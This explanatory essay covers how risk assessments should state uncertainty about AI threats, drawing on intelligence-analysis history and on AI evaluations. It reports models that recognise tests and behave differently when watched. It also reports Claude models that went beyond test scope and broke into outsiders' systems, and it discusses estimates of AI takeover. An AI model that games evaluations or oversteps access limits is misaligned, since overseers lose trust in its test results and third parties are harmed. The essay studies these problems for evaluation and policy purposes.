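# How expert risk assessments should state uncertainty about AI threats with little direct evidence

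## What does it mean to state uncertainty, and why is it hard for AI threats?

An expert risk assessment is a judgement, written for a decision-maker, about what harm could happen, how probable it is and how bad it would be. Governments commission these assessments for terrorist plots, food additives, the climate and, in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Assessors seldom know the answer, so they also have to state their uncertainty, which means explaining how well the evidence supports their judgement. This is hard for AI threats because there is often little direct evidence. Most of the feared catastrophes have not happened, so assessors usually have no past cases to count and must work from tests, near misses and argument.

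Two statements from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the result. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low but questioned the company's methods. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review's verdict the same way. Three weeks after the review, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field,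 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Both can be right, because METR's reviewers were judging one company's existing models, while Christiano was talking about whatever any developer might build by late 2029. The reviewers agreed mainly because those models' abilities were still limited. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano used "takeover" to mean a world in which AI systems are in charge and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He soon put a number on the word "high" in the lectures, and others followed, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

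| Judgement | Event | Systems and conditions | Period | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Anthropic's models | As of July 2026 | "low" |
| Christiano, lecture (Wells) | AI takeover | Any AI | Three years | "high" |
| Christiano, lecture (Wells) | AI takeover | Any AI, if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | "something like a coin flip" |
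| Christiano, lecture (Wilkins) | Misalignment leaves you dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | Any AI | One year | "maybe 20 percent" |
| Christiano, podcast (Constantin) | AI takeover | Any AI | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Christiano's figures are reasonably consistent with each other, because the 20% covers a wider event than the 10%, including collateral damage. But others did not always report them accurately. Wilkins's article opens by applying the coin toss to "the next year or so", though Wells gives the period as three years and the quotation includes a condition about speed. Constantin's headline turned a comparison between 10% and 1% into "about 10%". According to Wells's own subtitle, AI will "probably" kill most of us, but Christiano had called an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely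 of many causes can still have a probability well under one half.

### The terms

*Likelihood* is how probable the assessor thinks an event is. It can be stated as a number, such as "a 10% chance of rain tomorrow", or as a *verbal probability term*, such as "unlikely". *Confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, but might give the same figure for the outcome of an election in an unfamiliar country with very little confidence.

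Risk science, which grew out of nuclear and food safety, uses a concept similar to confidence that Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, call "strength of knowledge". An assessor rates it strong, moderate or weak. A careful study of scarce data still yields weak knowledge, so a weak rating is not a criticism of the assessor's skill. Jurkovic and colleagues were describing their confidence when they told readers that their review was "relatively lightweight" and rested solely on Anthropic's internal report. Readers cannot infer from that description whether the true risk is higher or lower than the reviewers thought.

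A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, while *risk* also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. An AI model that can write working malware is a hazard wherever it runs, but it poses less risk on a locked server with ten users than as a free download. "Low risk" can therefore mean that a disaster is unlikely, that the harm would be mild, or that some product of likelihood and severity is small.

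Wilson and colleagues use hiring software to show why an average is not enough to describe a risk. By a common legal standard, a hiring process is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If a tool averages 85% on this measure and its results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of them fall below 80%. Doubling the standard deviation raises that share to about 31%, even though the average is unchanged. For a tool that averages 75%, the same doubling lowers the share of unfair results from about 84% to 69%. Yet in the hiring studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results came without any estimate of variability.

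That scatter is *aleatory uncertainty*, the chance variation that remains even when someone understands a process well, as with the next roll of a fair die. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and evidence could reduce it. In the hiring case, the 80% line itself is a source of epistemic uncertainty, because nobody has shown that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Uncertainty about AI takeover is probably mostly epistemic. Researchers do not know what goals a given training process produces or whether their tests would reveal bad ones, and more research could in principle answer both questions.

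Past frequencies can't supply a probability for such an event, so the estimates in circulation are *subjective probabilities*, which express how strongly an assessor believes something given the available evidence. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems take over, and called this "just a 'wild guess'". The range gives the likelihood, and the disclaimer shows how little confidence he has in it. The quoted remark has no time limit, so Hinton's 10% is a very different claim from Christiano's 10% for a single year. Wilson and colleagues suggest tying such ranges to familiar events. For example, a chance between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of two heads in two coin flips and the chance of one head in one flip.

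*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If it rains on about ten of the hundred days for which a forecaster said "10%", the forecaster is well calibrated. Nobody can build up such a record for AI takeover. Suppose an observer thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and a year passes without a takeover. The chance of that was 90% under the higher figure and 99% under the lower, so the observer's belief in the higher figure should drop only from 50% to about 48%. A takeover would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to help. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as how AI systems will score on tests next year, but that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events.

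### Judging a harm before it happens

Waiting for better evidence carries risks, and so does acting without it. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from over 100 experts, call this the *evidence dilemma*. Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to resolve, because evidence about one generation of models becomes outdated when the next arrives. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR's October conclusion concerned models that were already three months old.

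The dilemma is milder for some threats than for others. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. Bengio and colleagues treat these harms as well documented, although systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain scarce. An assessor of AI fraud can therefore start from known cases and estimate how many there are. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover, or for a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that an AI model helped a novice to build. For these threats the assessor first needs a *threat model*, a description of how an AI system could contribute to a specified harm, step by step, and then has to judge whether each step is possible. Several companies had to act on this sort of judgement in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

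In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for accepting many kinds of indirect evidence. Medicine can rely on randomised trials, but they say the science of testing AI is too immature to support so strict a standard, so policy should also draw on case comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Accepting this range could admit weak evidence along with strong. That is a reason to tell readers which kind of evidence a judgement rests on, since the kinds fail in different ways.

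Laboratory tests, or *evaluations*, measure what a model can do or tends to do. They are repeatable, and developers can run them before release. Their particular weakness with AI is that the model may notice it is being tested. Christiano told the Toronto audience that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected before release.

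Incidents partly avoid that objection because their consequences are real. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. All 43 runs had internet access deliberately switched on and lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models, so 21% is not a rate for ordinary use.

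An incident rate can also change greatly with the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Staff found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 47,000. They then discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including one with a fourth incident, and widened the search to some 481 million, which turned up nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The rate fell because the larger pool included a great many transcripts in which no such break-in could have occurred, not because the models had behaved any better. An incident proves that something can happen, and it can expose a gap in a company's controls, but to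 estimate how likely it is, an assessor also has to know how many real opportunities there were.

Modelling and simulation let an assessor estimate risks that have not yet been observed, but the estimates depend on assumptions. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress to 2030 slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates dramatically, and a model of AI risk will produce very different results depending on which of these its builder assumes. Analogies are even less precise. Hinton observed in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This is a fair reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't provide a probability, and a critic can reply that in nature the less intelligent system did not design the more intelligent one. Bommasani and colleagues use history more modestly, drawing lessons from the early internet,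 consumer products and energy policy about how institutions handle early warnings.

Weighing all of this together takes expert judgement, which can include considerations that no test measures. For example, Christiano's view had shifted partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. But Bommasani and colleagues record that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Even if ten experts agreed, their opinions would not be ten independent pieces of evidence, because experts have mostly read the same tests and incident reports.

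### Honest and useful

Any statement made on evidence like this should be *honest*, claiming neither more nor less than the evidence supports, and *useful*, meaning it could change a decision. A statement can easily meet only one of these standards. "An AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out" is honest but nearly useless, since it was true ten years ago and would stay true after almost any new finding. A planner could use the estimate "The chance of takeover next year is 7.3%", but no existing evidence supports that much precision.

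A useful risk estimate needs to be precise only near the probability at which the decision changes. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would fully prevent a loss of *L*, which has probability *p*. On average the precaution pays for itself when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs 1 billion dollars and the loss would be 100 billion, the threshold is 1%. An official who faces that choice and trusts Christiano's judgement can act on the loose estimate "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If the precaution costs 10 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same estimate is too loose to settle the decision. This calculation is only a guide, because real precautions seldom prevent the whole loss and many people would refuse to put a price on human self-government.

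Statements of uncertainty can mislead in two ways. A *false alarm* leads the reader to think a threat is greater than the evidence supports, and *false reassurance* leads the reader to think it is smaller. Both depend on the evidence available at the time, not on the outcome, so a well-grounded warning of a 10% risk is not a false alarm just because nothing happens. These errors correspond to the two sides of the evidence dilemma, since a false alarm can lead to needless or badly aimed measures and false reassurance can leave people exposed to harm. A true statement can also mislead. For example, a minister who hears that METR agreed the risk was "low" may relax about the models that every company will release next year. That is false reassurance, because the statement covered only one company's models in July.

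## What can an assessor conclude when tests find no danger?

A clean test result makes a danger less probable only to the extent that the test was likely to find the danger if it existed. That likelihood is the test's *detection rate*. Someone who looks around a room and sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one, but the same look is poor evidence that there is no lost earring in the room.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a new AI model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be expected to have the capability. If a test detects 95% of the dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, it misses five. All 900 harmless models also pass, so five of the 905 models that pass, about 0.6%, are dangerous. If the test detects only 60%, it misses 40, and the probability that a model that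 passes is dangerous is 40 in 940, or 4.3%. At a 20% detection rate, that probability is 80 in 980, or 8.2%, not much below the initial 10%.

In general, if *p* is the probability before the test and *d* is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result as *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Detection rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
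|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44% |

A negative result is therefore some evidence that a model is harmless, though perhaps very little, provided the test is more likely to flag a dangerous model than a harmless one. A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first misses. If two tests each catch 60% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, two negative results lower the probability of danger from 10% to 1.7%. If both tests miss the same models, the probability stays at 4.3%, the same as after one test.

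### The rule of three

An assessor often wants to know how frequently a model does something harmful, rather than whether it can. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *r* is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no failures. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

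A short series of tests with no failures is compatible with a much higher failure rate. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an AI agent that can browse the web, testers gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of leaking private data, and it passed all eight. The rule of three is rough for so few trials, but an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. OpenAI also warned that its usual way of computing error margins, which repeatedly resamples the observed attempts, can make them too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%. Resampling eight passes always produces eight passes, so the method would show no uncertainty.

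The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the use the assessor cares about, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only one failure in five, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% after 300 trials with no observed failures. If the 300 trials are ten tasks repeated thirty times each, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, for which the upper bound is 26%.

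### Why AI tests miss dangers

AI tests break these assumptions in several ways, one of which is that their tasks are often unrepresentative. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, found that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world. As a result, tests can understate or overstate the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that the company's hacking puzzles do not test whether a model can plan and run a whole campaign, so they could miss a danger. But the company's simulated networks have no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, which makes an attack easier.

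Weak *elicitation*, meaning too little effort to draw out what a model can do, is a more one-sided problem because it tends to make models look less capable than they are. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed partway through. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches, and it scored below an older model on part of the test. Refusals can also look like inability. GPT-5.2-thinking declined or deflected 30% of the questions in one of OpenAI's biology tests, which explained an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI now counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This is sensible because someone may later find a way round the refusal.

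Test results also depend on how much help the model gets. In 30 unaided attempts at each setting, ChatGPT agent never completed an attack on OpenAI's imitation of a small online retailer, which puts the upper bound on its success rate near 10%. When given part of the solution as code, it succeeded most of the time. The 10% bound applies to an attacker who contributes nothing, so it offers little reassurance about a skilled one. OpenAI accordingly describes its test results as lower bounds on what a model can do.

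Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem, because running more trials does not solve it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can identify tests when asked, and a model that can do this may not do it unprompted.

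Testers also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of all six openly available models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses to an honesty test showed no sign of this distinction. Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested therefore has a low detection rate, and finding none is only weak evidence that the model did not recognize the test.

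Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also offered the innocent explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

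In the Bayesian example, suppose a test would catch 60% of dangerous models that took it for real use, but half of the dangerous models recognise it as a test and behave well. The detection rate falls to 30%, and a clean result leaves a 7.2% probability that the model is dangerous, instead of 4.3%. Recognition weakens the rule of three more, because a model that recognises one trial will probably recognise the next. Three hundred clean trials may then show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being watched. Li and colleagues point out that recognition can also produce false alarms, since a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

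### Four sentences that sound alike

Assessors describe negative results in four ways that readers easily confuse. "We did not look" means the probability of danger in the example stays at 10%. "We found no evidence" could mean 8.2% or 0.6%, because it omits the test's detection rate. "We found evidence against" is justified only when the test would probably have caught the danger. "We could not rule it out" means the remaining probability is above the level the assessor would accept as safe, which can happen after a clean result on a weak test or a worrying result on a good one.

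Confusing the first two can do great damage, as it did in Britain over BSE ("mad cow disease"). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and wrote in the model's system card that it had run no chemical-weapons tests of its own, because it gave priority to biology, and had relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. "Our own tests found no evidence of chemical danger" would have been true but badly misleading, because there were no such tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) similarly reports that the company did no in-house expert assessments of chemical risk and left them to outside testers.

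Conversely, readers may take a lack of "definitive" evidence to mean that there is no evidence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it added extra safeguards although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But SecureBio's testers had found that the agent could make a malicious actor's work easier, while other experts had found that it still gave wrong details that could set someone back by months.

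### "Cannot rule out" as a reason to act

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented use of the fourth sentence. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan described the worry that a novice terrorist could gain the means to build a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the stricter safeguards also applied to any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

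In one of the main tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an *uplift*, or improvement due to the model, of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

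The numbers support that caution. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, well within the reported margin of 13 points, the uplift would have been 2.86 times and over the limit. The trial also could only have returned "acceptable" or "unclear", because with a control score of 25% even a perfect plan would have produced an uplift of 4 times, which is below the threshold for "dangerous". On the other hand, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic considered such written exercises much weaker evidence than real attempts.

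Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the safeguards as a precaution the company could withdraw if further tests cleared the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps that summer. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted by Fortune (2025), admitted that the company "can't say for sure" that ChatGPT agent could enable a novice, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons knowledge, which the company uses to identify models approaching its danger threshold. It added safeguards while it studied whether the model had also crossed that threshold.

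"Cannot rule out" needs a threshold to be informative, whether it describes one model or AI catastrophe in general, because even a clean result on the test with a 95% detection rate leaves a 0.6% probability of danger. Suppose an assessor calls a danger "ruled out" once its probability is below 5%. If the probability was 10% before testing, a clean result on the test with a 60% detection rate is enough. With a threshold of 1%, the assessor would need a detection rate of at least 91%. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from "we could not rule it out" if they know the threshold and the detection rate, but almost nothing if they know neither.

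OpenAI's cyber assessment of February 2026 comes closer to this standard than most. The company chose three tests that any highly dangerous hacking model should pass, though a harmless one might pass them too. Earlier models had each failed at least one, which counted as evidence against the danger. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI said it could no longer rule the danger out and applied its stricter safeguards. That statement was informative because the same tests had allowed OpenAI to rule the danger out for earlier models.

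Anthropic's use of the phrase also distinguished between models, but less clearly. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 times, without the stricter safeguards. Yet Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the danger and scores above 80% as a sign of it. The company's own rules called for more evaluation when a score fell between those cut-offs. Anthropic could reasonably give more weight to the uplift trial, but a reader who saw only the two verdicts would not know of any doubt about Sonnet 4. A cut-off on a test score is still not a detection rate, and the company wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

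Ruling out dangers gets harder as models improve, because once every new model passes a test for a dangerous capability, that test can no longer help rule out the danger for any of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had become too easy for its models by early 2026, and the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

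Assessors can estimate a detection rate by training copies of a model to have a harmful ability and conceal it, then counting how many the testers catch. If the testers caught 12 of 20, the best estimate would be 60%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A clean result would then lower the original 10% to between 2.1% and 6.6%. That range assumes that a planted ability is as hard to find as one that arose by accident.

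## How do intelligence agencies report threats they cannot see directly?

In March 1951, American intelligence officers assessed whether the Soviet Union and its satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. They could see military preparations but did not know what Moscow had decided, and they wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

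Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, so they had approved the same phrase while disagreeing about how likely the attack was. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 303 analysts and policy officers and also found no consensus on "serious possibility". A follow-up estimate, *NIE 29/1* (1951), reported that the satellite states had become more able to attack with little warning, and that this gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility". Readers could not tell from this whether the odds had risen from 20% to 30%, from 65% to 75%, or hardly at all.

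Kent used an aerial photograph to explain why analysts need such language. They can report as fact that a new airfield has a 10,000-foot runway. They can only infer from its layout and the aircraft parked there that it is a military airfield. Kent put the strength of that case at about 90%. It may be impossible to know whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided.

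Kent's remedy was an early *probability lexicon*, a table that gives each probability term a numerical range. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried eleven terms but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could support. They settled on five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent reserved "possible" for important events to which analysts could not assign odds, and he wanted it used without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

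Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss a carefully defined meaning. Kent conceded the second point. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate, but the Defense Intelligence Agency later put it inside the cover of its own estimates and experimented with percentages in 1976 (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

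### High confidence in weapons that did not exist

Kent's table dealt only with likelihood. By the early 2000s, American intelligence estimates increasingly also stated confidence, but without defining it clearly. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the main findings of the best-known example, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had "moderate confidence" that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, and "low confidence" about when Saddam Hussein would use the weapons they thought he had.

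In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, readers could not tell whether "high confidence" meant the claim was very probable or the evidence was good. If it meant good evidence, it was hard to reconcile with the agencies' admission that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. The "moderate" rating covered two claims, one about the present and one about the end of the decade, that could hardly have had equally good support. The "low" ratings were attached to questions, such as when Saddam would use the weapons, and readers had to look elsewhere for the answers.

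After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, investigated the failure. Its *Case Study* accepts that Iraq's past behaviour made hidden weapons a reasonable hypothesis, but criticises the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. Almost all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found that a daily stream of reports could seem to confirm a claim even when every report came from the same source.

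Analysts also misread the absence of evidence. They had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes, and some took contradictory information as a further sign of concealment. If Iraq could hide its weapons from any search, a search would find nothing whether or not the weapons existed, so an empty search should have left the probability unchanged. Analysts could reasonably discount the lack of evidence, but not treat it as evidence that the weapons existed.

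Uncertainty also disappeared as analysts built one judgement on another. They wrote that Iraq had renewed chemical weapons production and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of agent. They based this largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which they based largely on treating a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of such activity. If a conclusion rests only on three steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

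Members of Congress who read only the public version saw even fewer doubts. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares that version with the parts of the classified estimate released after the war. The CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, so opinions read as facts. It had also cut the list of confidence levels and reduced the dissent of whole agencies to phrases such as "most analysts believe". Some cuts made the threat look smaller, such as removing the figure of up to 500 tonnes. But a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the public version made the agencies look surer and more united than they were.

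More candid wording might not have prevented the Iraq war. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, recount that the only American intelligence official to have met the informant known as Curveball warned the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said, but added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning".

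### The American and British rules

Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. A 2007 directive, ICD 203, told analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis, but again did not define the confidence levels. Senior readers remained confused, especially when a sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, now tells analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) not to combine the two in one sentence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

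| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
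| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges meet, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 20% may write either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have six gaps of about five points each, so about 30% of the scale has no term. With these gaps, analysts don't have to argue over whether 19% or 21% deserves the stronger word, and readers are less likely to confuse neighbouring terms. But a British analyst who thinks the chance is 7%, or exactly 50%, has to change the estimate or explain it in other words.

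The UK government chose its terms and ranges partly from research on how an average reader understands them. Even so, US and UK terms can give the same estimate a different tone. US analysts would call a 42% chance of an attack "unlikely", while UK analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who receives both reports may think the allies disagree.

American analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Separate sentences make it clearer that the two are different: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source." Kent had noticed a related problem with "we believe it likely". In his scheme both "we believe" and "likely" meant about 75%, so a literal reader might multiply them and get 56%, when the writer meant 75% and added "we believe" only out of modesty.

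Probability and confidence are linked even when an agency states them in separate sentences. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University illustrated this with two fictional countries in a 2019 paper, which ODNI released in 2024. They found it plausible to write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. They called it nonsensical to write with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because a probability that high requires good evidence. A very low probability can rest on thin evidence about the particular case, but only when there is a background rate to rely on. Someone who knows nothing about either country can still say that an invasion tomorrow is very unlikely, because few countries invade a neighbour on any given day.

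The directive's other rules matter at least as much as its table. Analysts should explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in what they know. They should state any assumption an argument depends on and what follows if it is wrong. They should consider other explanations, say whether their view has changed since the last report and, where appropriate, name *indicators*, which are future observations that would change the judgement. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

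Under these rules, the Iraq estimate would have had to state that its case assumed continued concealment, and to say what inspectors could find, or fail to find, that would count against it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* gives British analysts somewhat more freedom, saying that they "may" state explicitly that a judgement depends on an assumption, where American analysts "should".

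### The origin of COVID-19

In January 2025, the CIA concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one, after long saying it could not decide. It had low confidence in this conclusion and still considered both explanations plausible. Analysts had no new intelligence but re-examined what they already had after the agency's outgoing director asked them for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. Kent had described the same pressure sixty years earlier, when officials refused to accept that something was impossible to estimate and threatened to ask someone less qualified.

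If the two origins are the only possibilities, "more likely" means any probability above 50%. A small change in an analyst's estimate of the probability of a laboratory origin, from 48% to 52%, would then switch the analyst from favouring a natural origin to favouring a laboratory one. "Low confidence" suggested that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", as Fortune (2025) explained, not that a laboratory origin was improbable.

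The statement quoted by CBS News put the confidence level and the comparison of likelihoods in one sentence, the kind of mixture that ICD 203 is meant to prevent. It came from a spokesperson, and "more likely than" is not a term in the American table, so it may not have broken the letter of the rule. But it left journalists to separate the two ideas, and their headlines varied:

- CP24 (2025), a Canadian broadcaster, kept both parts, reporting that the CIA believed a laboratory origin likely but had low confidence in its finding.
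- KSL's headline kept "more likely" and left the confidence level to the article.
- Fox 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) also omitted the low confidence from its headline and mentioned it in the text.
- The Daily Mail's headline began "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, judged a misrepresentation.

CP24 fit both the likelihood and the confidence into a short headline, but it changed "more likely than a natural origin" to "likely", which means at least 55% in the American table. The Daily Mail made a much larger error by leaving out both.

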